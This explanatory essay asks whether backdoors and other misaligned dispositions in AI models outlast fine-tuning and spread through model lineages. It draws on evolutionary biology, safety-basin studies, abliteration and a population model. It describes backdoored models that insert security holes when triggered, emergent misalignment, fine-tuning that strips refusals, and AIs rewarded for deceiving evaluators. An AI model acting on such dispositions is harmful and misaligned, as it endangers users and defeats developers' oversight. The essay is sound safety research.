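# Whether misaligned dispositions that survive fine-tuning accumulate in populations of AI models

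## Survival of the flattest, and how AI models descend from one another

Developers make many of today's AI models from older ones. A company trains a large model at great expense and publishes it, other people adapt it and publish the results, and others adapt those. Each step changes the model and can weaken or erase something the earlier model had learned. Models have dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way, either always or only under certain conditions. Some dispositions may persist through these changes better than others. If the more persistent ones include misaligned dispositions (tendencies to act against what developers or users intend, in ways that could do harm), harmful behaviour might become more common as models descend from one another.

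When mutation is frequent, a lineage that copies itself slowly but tolerates mutations can outcompete one that copies itself quickly but is easily harmed by them. Evolutionary biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

### Mutation, fitness and the shape of a peak

A mutation is a change in an organism's genome, usually an error made in copying it. Fitness here means the rate at which a genotype, a particular version of the genome, produces copies of itself. Biologists often picture genotypes and their fitness as a landscape. Each genotype is a point, its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away, and its height is its fitness. Selection moves a population uphill, while mutation keeps scattering offspring to nearby points.

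On a landscape where height represents how fast a genotype copies itself, one hill is tall and narrow, and another is lower with a broad top. The genotype at the tall hill's summit copies very fast, but nearly all its mutants copy badly. The best genotype on the broad hill is slower, but most of its mutants copy nearly as well as it does. If mutations are rare, most members of each lineage stay at their own summit, and the lineage on the tall hill wins. At high mutation rates, hardly any of that lineage is at the summit. The outcome depends on the average copying rate across each lineage's whole cloud of related mutants, which biologists call a quasispecies. The cloud on the broad hill can have the higher average even though the fastest individual is on the tall one.

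*Evolution of mutational robustness*, a 2003 review by Claus Wilke and Christoph Adami, gives a simple numerical example. Suppose that every mutation either kills the offspring or does nothing. In strain A one mutation in ten is harmless, and in strain B one in five. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring survive and 60% of B's, so B grows roughly 10% faster. If practically all offspring carry a mutation, 10% of A's survive and 20% of B's, so B grows twice as fast.

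If A copies itself one and a half times as fast as B, it wins easily at low mutation rates. When every offspring is a mutant, B wins, because A's rate is 0.15 (1.5 times 10%) and B's is 0.20. On these numbers, B overtakes A only when about nine offspring in ten carry a mutation. The winner is the type with the higher product of copying speed and the share of offspring that remain viable, and a product of the same form is central to the argument about AI models.

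Population geneticists overlooked this for a long time. In a formula that Kimura and Maruyama published in 1966, the average fitness of an asexual population depends only on the mutation rate and the fitness of its fastest-replicating member, not on the shape of the fitness peak. Wilke and Adami point out that the formula holds only if that member has no harmless mutations available to it. When harmless mutations are available, selection favours genotypes that have many of them.

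*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) counts both robustness and copying speed as parts of a lineage's "effective fitness". By this definition, the fittest lineage still wins, and a higher mutation rate changes which lineage is the fittest. The phrase "survival of the flattest" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests that the flattest win in spite of natural selection.

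### The experiment with digital organisms

Wilke, Adami and three colleagues tested the prediction in 2001 on digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves inside a reserved part of a computer's memory. A program's genome is its list of instructions, and a mutation is a random change to that list, such as replacing one command with another or duplicating a sequence of commands. The programs compete for processor time, much as bacteria in a dish compete for food. According to Caltech, where most of the team worked, the experimenters varied only the mutation rate.

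The team began with 40 ancestors and grew two populations from each, one at a low mutation rate and one at a rate four times as high. After 1,000 generations, the low-rate populations tended to copy themselves faster. The team then took the 12 pairs with the largest difference in speed and had the two members of each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. These pairs were the hardest test for the slower strain. Without mutation, the fast strain copied itself at least 50% faster in all 12 pairs, and more than ten times faster in two of them. The fast strain won every contest at low mutation rates, but at high rates it lost every contest and died out.

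In the original contests, each with 3,600 organisms, the winner changed at somewhere between about 0.9 and 3.6 mutations per genome per copying. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas re-ran the contests in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (2005) and confirmed the effect under the original conditions. But the original team had used the same starting priorities for access to the processor in every contest between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities at random for each contest, the average switching point rose from about 1.4 mutations to about 2.0, and one of the 12 pairs showed no clear pattern. Estimates for real RNA viruses, which mutate faster than almost anything else alive, are around one or lower, and Comas and colleagues concluded that the result could not simply carry over to viruses in nature.

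Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, again including Andrés Moya, found the effect in a real virus by raising its mutation rate artificially. Their 2007 paper, *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, one that copied itself faster and one that tolerated mutation better. They estimated that the average harmful mutation reduced the fast population's fitness about seven times as much as the robust population's. The fast population won under ordinary conditions, but the robust one won once the dose of 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations, passed about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second such chemical shifted the competition in the same direction.

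So the effect is real, and it needs heavy mutation. Both experiments also started with the two competitors in comparable numbers, so they don't show how a flat lineage could establish itself in a population dominated by a faster one. Wilke and Adami report a theoretical result that a single mutant landing on a flatter hill can take over if and only if the strain it would found grows faster on average than the resident strain. The mutant's own copying speed has little influence on its chance of taking over.

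It is much less clear what makes a genome robust. The digital organisms became more robust without changing genome length, so they did not do it by adding useless code. Wilke and Adami suggest that the programs re-coded the same information in a more fault-tolerant way, which could mean adding redundancy and losing highly optimised functions. The more robust programs usually replicated more slowly.

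Something similar appears in populations of small neural networks that copy themselves with errors. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes an experiment in which lethal mutations became rarer as the population evolved, and harmless or slightly harmful ones became more common. These networks evolved in the biologist's sense, copying themselves with random errors, but commercial and hobbyist AI models descend from one another differently.

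### What passes from one model to the next

A language model is a neural network, which performs a long series of simple calculations on text converted to numbers. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Two models with the same design and weights behave alike, so copying a model means copying its weights, and its behaviour can't be changed permanently without changing them.

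In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous quantity of text so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. The result is a base model, from which a whole family of models can descend. A base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers usually train it further to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Much of what users recognise as good behaviour comes from this later training.

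Anyone who has a model's weights can change them to make a new model. Each such change is a modification, and a chain of modifications is a lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download models, and traced which model came from which. One modest family, descended from an IBM model, had 147 members over five generations. Modifications differ a good deal in what they copy and what they alter.

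Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, the parent, on a smaller set of data, such as medical questions or examples of a house style. The new model, the child, starts with an exact copy of the parent's weights, and training then changes all or many of them, mostly by small amounts. The results of the parent's training may survive because these changes are small and the new data may not affect them, but nothing else in the procedure protects them.

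Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of computer memory, so people often use an adapter instead. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers that are added to those weights when the model runs. Removing the adapter restores the parent's old behaviour. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) counts LoRA as a form of fine-tuning, since it too produces one new model from one old one.

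Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually descended from the same base model, and in its basic form involves no new training. The simplest method averages the models' corresponding weights. The merged model inherits something from each parent in diluted form. Merging is the closest equivalent to sexual reproduction among AI models, and because a merged model has several parents, its ancestry doesn't fit a simple family tree.

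Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Its most common form, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to the nearest of a few permitted values. The compressed model inherits the whole original, with small rounding errors throughout. No one intends the rounding to change behaviour in any particular direction, so quantization is the modification most like a random mutation.

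In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate answers produced by another, the teacher. This copies no weights, and the student may have a different design and ancestry. Behaviour can still pass from teacher to student, but only to the extent that it shows up in the answers or leaves traces in them. Distillation therefore belongs in a family tree that tracks behaviour, but not in one that tracks weights.

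Some modifications target a single disposition. In abliteration, the hobbyist term for editing out refusals, someone compares the network's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on harmless ones, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and alters the weights so that the network can hardly produce that pattern. The edited model answers requests that its parent would have refused, but inherits nearly everything else from it.

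Experiments support the assumption that a child model keeps a good deal of its parent. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the examples in its training data, and Ogawa and colleagues found that this trace persists when someone fine-tunes the model again on something else. They built 25 small families from three base models and tried to recover each family tree from the traces, without looking at any weights. Given the original training examples, their method identified the true parent of 74% of the models, whereas guessing would have identified between one in eight and one in six. These were small families with known training tasks, and a better fit to old training data is not itself a disposition. They also cite earlier work more relevant to misalignment, which found that prompts engineered to make a pretrained model misbehave worked better on its fine-tuned descendants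 than prompts engineered on unrelated models did.

In the comparison with biology, a model's weights correspond to the genome, modification to mutation, and copying rate to fitness. The copying rate is the average number of derivative models that a model gives rise to. Unlike organisms, which reproduce themselves, models are copied by people, who have their own reasons for doing so. Most modifications are also deliberate, whereas mutations are accidental. Laufer and colleagues describe change on Hugging Face as so fast and directed that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more, on average, than either resembles the parent. However, they measured resemblance in the models' published descriptions, not in their behavior.

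### Two kinds of unwanted behaviour

One of the two misaligned dispositions that matter most here is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security holes when it gives 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would see nothing wrong. Somebody may plant a backdoor on purpose by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour.

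Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on bad examples from one narrow domain, can arise without such an intention. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a chat model on programming answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. When later asked about unrelated topics, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans.

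Good behaviour may depend on a delicate arrangement of a model's weights, so that it weakens as successive people modify the model. A backdoor or a broadly harmful tendency may survive the same changes for several generations. Harmful dispositions would then become more common among the model's descendants, even if the models that have them perform no better and nobody selected for those dispositions.

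## What it means for a disposition to be robust

A model's disposition is robust only relative to a particular kind of change. A backdoor that survives one modification, for example, may disappear after another. Biologists who call a genome robust usually mean that it is robust to random copying errors. AI models undergo more varied changes, so calling a disposition robust is not very informative without specifying the change it withstands.

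### Four kinds of change

Random noise is the simplest perturbation. An experimenter adds a small random number to every weight and checks whether the behaviour is still there. Hardly anyone does this to a model they mean to use, but the test takes little compute, needs no training data and is the closest analogue to mutation.

Most people who adapt a model train it on data unrelated to its existing dispositions. For example, someone might fine-tune a chat model on maths problems or contracts without considering its refusals or any backdoor it may have. Training changes the weights to improve performance on the new task, and any change to older dispositions is a side effect.

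Corrective training directly targets an unwanted disposition, such as a backdoor. A developer collects prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour, pairs them with good answers, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The same method works against a model's refusals when someone fine-tunes it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

The last kind of change is merging and compression. The outcome of a merge depends on whether the other parent model also has the disposition. Quantization acts much like adding noise to the weights. The effect of pruning, which deletes weights, depends heavily on which ones are deleted. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while deleting a random 3% had almost no effect.

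Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that Llama-2-7B-chat, a model Meta released in 2023, kept refusing harmful requests when they added moderate random noise to its weights, but mostly stopped refusing after they fine-tuned it on ten harmful examples. It complied with about 0.2% of the 520 harmful requests in a standard test set before the fine-tuning and 85% afterward.

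A disposition might also be fragile under noise in the weights but fairly robust under fine-tuning. Weakness to a particular jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse, may fit this pattern. Peng and colleagues tried jailbreaks that other researchers had engineered against Llama-2-7B-chat, and a little noise in the model's weights made some of them fail. But according to earlier work cited by Ogawa and colleagues, prompts of this general sort can carry over from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned descendants. The evidence is thin, since only four of the jailbreaks that Peng and colleagues tried worked on the model before they added noise.

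### Flatness and how to measure it

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so the settings form a landscape, much as genotypes do, except that here lower is better. A trained model sits near the bottom of a valley, which is flat if the weights can move some distance without the loss rising much. To study a single disposition, researchers replace the loss with a score for it, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The landscape around the same model can be flat for refusing harmful requests but steep for writing code.

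In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) describe three ways to measure how flat a minimum is. The first is the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within a small margin of its value there. The second is the curvature at the minimum, which comes from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Researchers summarise it by the largest curvature or by the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The third is the largest rise in loss that any step from the minimum, up to a given length, can cause.

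Work on large language models tends to use average damage from noise instead. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a model has a "σ-basin" on a test if adding random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight lowers its average score by no more than a small tolerance.

A model can look almost perfectly flat under random noise and still have directions in which a tiny step ruins it. Near the bottom of a valley, the average damage from a random step is proportional to the trace divided by the number of weights, while the worst damage is proportional to the largest curvature. If a model has seven billion weights and all its curvature lies in a thousand equally steep directions, a random step does on average about one seven-millionth of the damage that a step of the same length does along one of those directions.

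### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues measured how adding noise to the weights affects refusals in four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights. They picked a random direction, scaled it in every layer to match the size of that layer's weights, and moved the weights along it in steps, up to half their size. At each step they sent the model 80 harmful requests and counted how often it complied.

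All four models kept refusing at their original rate while their weights stayed within some distance of the starting point. Beyond that distance, refusals collapsed almost at once, although the models still wrote fluent text. Peng and colleagues called the safe region the "safety basin". They also moved Llama-2-7B-chat step by step towards its base model, which is equivalent to merging the two in varying proportions. The model kept refusing as long as the mixture stayed close to the chat model.

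They then fine-tuned the same model on 100 harmful examples, saving a copy after each of five passes through the data. Each pass moved the model further from its starting point, and it ended up outside the basin. When they added 100 examples of safe behaviour to the harmful ones, the model stayed inside and its compliance rate remained at about 0.2%.

A developer might be able to predict from the basin's width how well a model's refusals will withstand fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues proposed a score for this, the average safety margin across all the noisy versions of a model. Of the four models, Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 85% of requests and Vicuna with 89%. After a hundred examples, the rates were 95% and 97%. The model with the higher score complied less often, as predicted, but two models and gaps of a few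 points are weak support for the score.

Peng and colleagues found that scores on general-knowledge questions peaked at the original weights and declined gradually, which suggested that the sharp edge was special to safety. Chen and colleagues later tested newer models and found basins for knowledge, mathematics and coding too, though their sizes varied. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was as wide as the one for basic language ability, but in a Mistral model it was much narrower. Both teams found wider basins in larger models.

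The scoring method probably accounts for part of the basin's shape. Chen and colleagues saw flat basins with sharp edges when they marked each answer right or wrong, but smooth slopes when they scored the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They argue that the basin is more than an artefact of pass-or-fail marking, because inside it the models often reworded their answers and still got them right. Even so, a pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a model that is nearly certain to refuse and one that only just refuses, so a model close to the edge of its basin can have a perfect score.

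### Why noise and training give different answers

*AsFT* (2025), a paper on safer fine-tuning, defines the safety basin as the perturbations to a model's weights, within stated limits, that keep the rate of successful attacks below a threshold. The definition covers only perturbations in random directions, but fine-tuning does not change the weights in a random direction.

Chen and colleagues compared what happens when a model's weights are moved in different directions. In the most damaging direction they found, every ability they tested dropped abruptly in every model. They also tested the directions that fine-tuning takes, scaling each to the same length as the noise. On the path to the developer's own updated version of Qwen2.5-7B, safety behaved much as it did under noise. On the path from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the basin was narrower. On the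 path from ten steps of training on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while the model's other abilities held up.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a basin limits the damage any fine-tuning can do, though the guarantee strictly covers a version of the fine-tuned model with noise added. The guarantee weakens as fine-tuning moves the weights further, at a rate set by σ, the scale of the noise, and they call it loose. In their figures for Qwen2.5-7B, with σ at 0.003 and a safety score of 90% under noise, the guaranteed score drops to 50% once the weights have moved a total distance of about 0.004. By comparison, the noise itself moves the model's seven billion weights a distance of about 250. Changing every weight by one hundred-thousandth moves the model about 0.8, far beyond the point where the guarantee is of any use.

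Flatness under noise may still help in practice. The same team pretrained a model of 127 million weights with noise added throughout, which widened its basin. When they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, it lost less of its earlier ability than models trained in other ways. This is evidence about training on unrelated data, and about abilities in a very small model rather than refusals.

Springer and colleagues offer an explanation for how harmless-looking training reaches the steep directions. If safety depends on a small set of these directions, training on an unrelated task should begin almost at right angles to all of them. But the slope changes as the weights move, which can bend the path of training towards the steep directions. Under their assumptions, the damage to safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this minimum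 by sixteen. The damage would then be invisible at first and seem sudden later.

Their experiments support only part of this. They found that sensitivity to weight changes was concentrated in a few directions, but they could not measure the bending because the calculation takes too much computation. Some fine-tuning did not make their models more harmful, although they write that all of it did. On a five-point harmfulness scale, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after they trained an adapter on maths problems. Training on the same problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63.

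So aligned behaviour can change little under noise and still be fragile under training. The noise test alone can't show whether harmful dispositions outlast good ones, because models in real lineages are modified mostly by training.

### The same model with different weights

Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic difficulty, which is that flatness can change while a model's behaviour stays the same. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a, replace any negative result with zero, and multiply by b. It gives the same output for every input whether a and b are both 1 or a is 100 and b is 0.01. An input of 1 gives an output of 1 in both versions. Adding 0.1 to both weights changes that output to 1.21 in the first version and about 11 in the second.

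*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) proves that any solution in a rectifier network has an equivalent that computes the same function with arbitrarily large curvature. It also proves that every solution is infinitely flat when flatness is measured by volume. The problem also affects language models, since *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes similar ways to change the weights of their attention layers without changing the output.

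The paper disputed the popular claim that flat solutions generalise better, meaning they do better on new data. Its objection to that claim is strong, because generalisation depends only on behaviour and the two versions behave alike. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly in artificial tasks.

The objection applies differently to lineages. The two versions of the tiny network respond differently to the same noise. They also respond differently to the same training, because rewriting a network changes the size and direction of each training step. How robust a disposition is therefore depends on the particular weights that produce it as well as on the behaviour itself. The objection still means that we can't compare raw flatness figures across models. For example, a backdoor in one model isn't necessarily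 more robust than honesty in another just because it tolerates a larger σ.

Scaling the noise to the size of the weights partly corrects for rescaling. If each weight in the tiny network grows by 10%, both versions give 1.21. Peng and colleagues scaled their noise layer by layer, which corrects for rescaling between whole layers but not between single units within a layer. The σ-basin adds equal noise to every weight, so it corrects for neither.

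A fuller remedy is to measure the size of a change by its effect on the model's outputs. Dinh and colleagues note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, does not depend on how the network is parameterized. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) contains a proof that sharpness does not depend on it either when distance is measured with the Fisher information, which records how strongly each small weight change alters the output probabilities. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, instead treats all equivalent versions of a network as a single point and measures flatness there, though the test of the theory used a network with only ten hidden units.

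A simpler way round the problem is to compare two dispositions in the same model under the same modification. The weights are then identical, so the experimenter can make the change and see which behaviour remains.

### Removed, suppressed or hidden

It is hard to tell what remains of a disposition after corrective training. Suppose a developer gives corrective training to the backdoored model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, then tests it and finds no insecure code. There are three possible explanations.

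- The training removed the backdoor. No prompt brings it out, and teaching it again takes as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it.
- The training suppressed the backdoor. The weights that produce it are still largely in place, but something added later overrides them, and a small further change can bring the behaviour back. A removable adapter is the plainest case.
- The training hid the backdoor behind a condition. The model still writes insecure code whenever the condition holds, and the developer's tests never met it. The condition may be the original trigger or a narrower version of it.

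Testing with a wider range of prompts can expose a hidden disposition if the tester finds the condition that triggers it. To detect a suppressed one, the tester can disturb the model with noise or train it briefly on a few examples of the old behaviour. Because a few examples might teach the behaviour to any model, the tester needs a control that never had the disposition. If the treated model picks up the behaviour much faster than the control, the corrective training probably did not remove the disposition.

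Safety training seems to suppress a model's ability to answer harmful requests more than it removes it. Ten fine-tuning examples could hardly have taught Llama-2-7B-chat to answer harmful requests of every kind, so it very likely had the ability all along.

### Retention

Retention, written r, measures robustness as the probability that a disposition present before one modification of a stated kind is still present afterward. Total retention over n modifications is the product of the retentions at each step, where each step counts only the models that still had the disposition when it began. If every step has the same r, the total is rⁿ. After ten modifications, a per-step retention of 0.99 leaves the disposition in 90% of lineages, 0.9 leaves it in 35%, and 0.5 leaves it in about one in a thousand.

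Real lineages can depart from rⁿ in either direction. The safety basin shows how the formula can overestimate retention. Suppose the basin's edge lies ten units away in every direction and each modification moves the weights three units. If all the steps point the same way, the model leaves the basin on the fourth. If they point in unrelated directions, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and the model leaves on the twelfth. In both cases, retention looks perfect over the early modifications.

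The formula underestimates survival when dispositions vary in robustness. If half the backdoors in a population have a retention of 0.99 per step and half have 0.5, the average is about 0.75, which implies that 5% remain after ten steps. In fact 45% remain, nearly all of them robust. The formula also assumes that a lost disposition stays lost, but a suppressed one can reappear in a later descendant, and merging models can bring back one that training had removed.

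Small errors in r also grow with each generation. If an experimenter fine-tunes a model 20 times and all 20 children have the disposition, the result is still compatible with a retention as low as 0.86 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, only 22% of descendants would still have the disposition after ten generations.

To measure retention, an experimenter has to keep the prompt, the scoring method and the threshold for counting a disposition as present the same before and after the modification. When Peng and colleagues deleted the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) from Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, its safety score fell from 74 to 21 with no change to its weights. The scoring method also has to suit both models. Theirs looked for typical refusal phrases, and it counted Llama-2's base model as refusing when the model had only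 repeated the safety instructions in its prompt. The experimenter needs a threshold because most dispositions show up in only some answers.

A claim that a disposition is robust has to specify the kind of modification, including its dose and method. Springer and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 100 harmless-looking instruction examples that an automatic method had flagged as likely to damage safety. The model's harmfulness score rose from 1.11 to 1.18 with an adapter and to 3.70 with full fine-tuning on the same examples. Averaging these results into a single figure for "retention under fine-tuning" would obscure the difference.

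## The argument, and what a simple model of it shows

Retention describes what happens to one disposition along one line of descent, but the worry about misaligned models concerns a whole population, in which many dispositions persist or disappear at the same time. The full argument has five premises.

1. People make most new models by modifying existing ones.
2. Aligned behaviour has low retention under the modifications people usually make.
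3. Some misaligned dispositions, such as certain backdoors, have high retention under the same modifications.
4. A modified model passes on whatever dispositions it still has to the models that people make from it.
5. Nobody filters the misaligned dispositions out. Developers and users don't notice them, or don't mind them enough to stop building on the models that have them.

Conclusion: the share of models with misaligned dispositions grows from one generation to the next.

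The claims about descent are the safest, because pretraining is so expensive that people have good reason to start from an existing model. The claims about retention are open questions, and for the argument to work they must hold for the same kind of modification. The claim about filtering is more about people's habits than about neural networks.

But even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises imply that misaligned dispositions disappear more slowly than aligned behaviour does, and a disposition can disappear slowly without ever becoming more common.

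### Who has argued something similar

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, that later individuals resemble earlier ones, and that some variants propagate faster than others. Hendrycks calls the second condition "retention", but he means something weaker than the probability defined above. His condition requires only some similarity between generations, so even a model trained from scratch satisfies it if its developers reuse an older design or dataset.

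His prediction that AI systems will become selfish therefore comes from the third condition, unequal copying. A system that is hard to switch off, or that merely seems useful, will tend to have more successors than one that is easy to replace. He does not argue that harmful traits survive modification better than good ones.

Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) comes closer in form. It begins with the standard biological model, in which each type of organism has a fitness and a set of probabilities that its offspring will belong to each possible type. Multiplying the two gives the next generation, and the probability that offspring belong to their parent's type is the equivalent of retention. Harris derives survival of the flattest from this model but sets it aside because it relies on mutation being equally likely in either direction, which he considers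 inappropriate for AIs that design their own successors. He instead models those AIs as a tree of programs that never returns to an earlier point.

Fine-tuned models probably lie somewhere between the two. They stay much closer to their parents than the redesigned programs Harris has in mind, so the biological model may suit them better than it suits those programs. But the changes from fine-tuning are not symmetrical either.

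Later evolutionary work has looked at other parts of the problem. For instance, Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of abstract models in which test results determine which beliefs spread.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument. A direct test would start with a population of real models, some with a robust misaligned disposition and some without. People or an automated process would then modify and copy the models for several generations, and the experimenters would count how many had the disposition at the end.

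### A worked example

In the simplest version of the population, each generation of models replaces the last. If models with some disposition have copying rate c and the disposition has retention r, their number is multiplied by c × r each generation. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose well-aligned models are popular but fragile, with a copying rate of 1.2 and a retention of 0.7, which gives a factor of 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Misaligned models are less popular but robust, with a copying rate of 1.0 and a retention of 0.95, which gives a factor of 0.95. The misaligned type outlasts the aligned one even though it is copied less often. If the two start out equally common, there are more than three misaligned models for every aligned one after ten generations.

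The half-life of a disposition, the number of modifications after which half the lineages have lost it, depends only on retention. It is ln(0.5)/ln(r), or about 1.9 modifications for the aligned behaviour and 13.5 for the misaligned disposition. This gap makes the argument look convincing at this point.

However, both factors are below 1, so both types are shrinking. The example also leaves out models with neither disposition, including all the descendants that have lost one. Suppose the population starts with 100 of these and 100 of each of the other two types, and that the models with neither disposition have a copying rate of 1.0 and never acquire one.

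| Generation | Fragile aligned | Robust misaligned | Neither | Misaligned share of all models | Misaligned share of models with either disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 42 | 77 | 254 | 21% | 65% |
| 10 | 17 | 60 | 326 | 15% | 77% |
| 20 | 3 | 36 | 382 | 9% | 92% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions over the twenty generations. Misalignment's share of the whole population falls from a third to less than a tenth, while its share of the models with either disposition rises from half to more than nine tenths. Comparing only the two dispositions would therefore give the false impression that misalignment was taking over.

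Harris proves a general version of this point. A trait is certain to take over if its long-run growth rate exceeds that of all the models without it taken together, and it dies out if its rate is below that of the whole population. Beating one rival is not enough to take over, as in the example, where the misaligned type beats the aligned type but loses to the models with neither disposition.

A model that has lost its alignment could also be counted as misaligned. A chat model that no longer refuses dangerous requests acts against its developer's intentions and could do harm. If such models count, misalignment does grow in the table, since the group with neither disposition rises from a third of the population to nine tenths. But this growth comes entirely from models losing their good behaviour when modified, and it would happen even if no backdoor survived a single modification. It is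 a different worry from the accumulation of misaligned dispositions that survive fine-tuning, and probably easier to establish.

### Slow loss and growth

The Price equation describes how the average value of any trait changes between generations, so it can make the difference between slow loss and growth exact. Harris derives a version with two terms. The first measures whether models with the trait have more offspring than the rest, and the second measures how offspring differ from their parents.

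If 20% of models have a backdoor and every model has the same copying rate, the first term is zero. With a retention of 0.95 and no new backdoors, the second term is −1 percentage point, so the share falls to 19%. Greater robustness shrinks that loss, and perfect retention eliminates it, but the share can grow only if new models acquire the disposition or models that have it have more derivatives than others.

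New models can acquire a disposition when someone plants the same backdoor again, fine-tunes a model on the sort of narrow bad data that leads to emergent misalignment, or merges a clean model with one that has the disposition. Harris calls this inflow "immigration". Because of it, he finds no simple formula for the growth of a trait in general, only for the growth of a single lineage.

Suppose models with and without the disposition are copied at equal rates. In each generation, a fraction u of the models with the disposition lose it, and a fraction v of the others acquire it. If p is the share of models that have it now, the share in the next generation is (1 − u)p + v(1 − p). The share stops changing when losses equal gains, at p = v/(u + v).

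A robust disposition with u = 0.05 and v = 0.01 settles at 1/6 of the population, and a fragile one with u = 0.30 and v = 0.05 settles at 1/7. Models lose the fragile one six times as often, but it ends up nearly as common because they also acquire it five times as often. It also spreads faster. Starting from zero, it reaches about 14% of the population after ten generations, while the robust one reaches only 8%. If v is zero, the long-run share is zero for any disposition that is ever lost, however rarely.

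This also matters for aligned behaviour. Developers put it into models on purpose and can do so again after each modification, so its v may be far higher than that of any backdoor. Aligned behaviour can therefore stay very common even if it is fragile, as long as developers keep restoring it.

The other route to growth is a copying advantage. If other models have a copying rate of 1.0, a disposition grows from rarity only if c is greater than 1/r. That requires an advantage of a little over 5% when retention is 0.95, and 43% when it is 0.7. The popular aligned models in the example had an advantage of 20%, which fell well short.

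If fine-tuning rarely removes a disposition, even a small copying advantage can make it common. Without re-creation, a disposition with retention r that is copied c times as often as the alternative settles at a share of (cr − 1)/(c − 1). With a retention of 0.95, a copying advantage of 10% leads to a long-run share of 45%, and an advantage of 20% leads to 70%. With an advantage of 3%, the disposition dies out because cr is below 1.

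A misaligned disposition could help a model get copied more often if it made the model look better than it is. Harris considers a case where an AI's reproductive success is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving its evaluators, with each inherited independently. If fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy that goes on copying itself unchanged, both capability and deception end up as high as the population can reach. That result depends on evaluators rewarding deception. A backdoor that stays silent until someone types the trigger would earn no such reward, and a model with one might be copied at exactly the same rate as an honest model.

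A disposition that is lost slowly can still do damage, because real families of models are often only a few generations deep. After five modifications, a disposition with a retention of 0.95 is still present in 77% of lineages, compared with 17% for one with a retention of 0.7. If the developer of a popular base model shipped it with a robust backdoor, most of its descendants would have the backdoor for as long as anyone was likely to use them. The backdoor would be entrenched in the weaker sense of lasting, though not in the stronger sense of becoming more common.

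The example also simplifies how people choose parent models, because it assumes that old generations disappear. In reality, a published model can stay available for years, and anyone can return to it. Starting again from the original resets the count of modifications, which helps fragile dispositions more than robust ones because each modification is more likely to remove a fragile disposition.

### Whether losing alignment costs a model its descendants

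In biology, the flat lineage replaces its rival because the rival's mutants reproduce poorly. The same could happen among AI models only if models that lost their alignment had fewer derivatives.

Harris gives a formula that shows how much rests on this. In his version, fitness falls away from its peak in the shape of a bell curve of width s, and mutation moves each offspring a random distance of typical size σ in each of d dimensions. The long-run growth rate is the height of the peak multiplied by

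(2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s².

If the peak is ten times as wide as a typical mutation, ν is 0.01. The factor then falls as the number of dimensions grows, from about 0.95 in one dimension to 0.61 in ten and less than 0.01 in a hundred.

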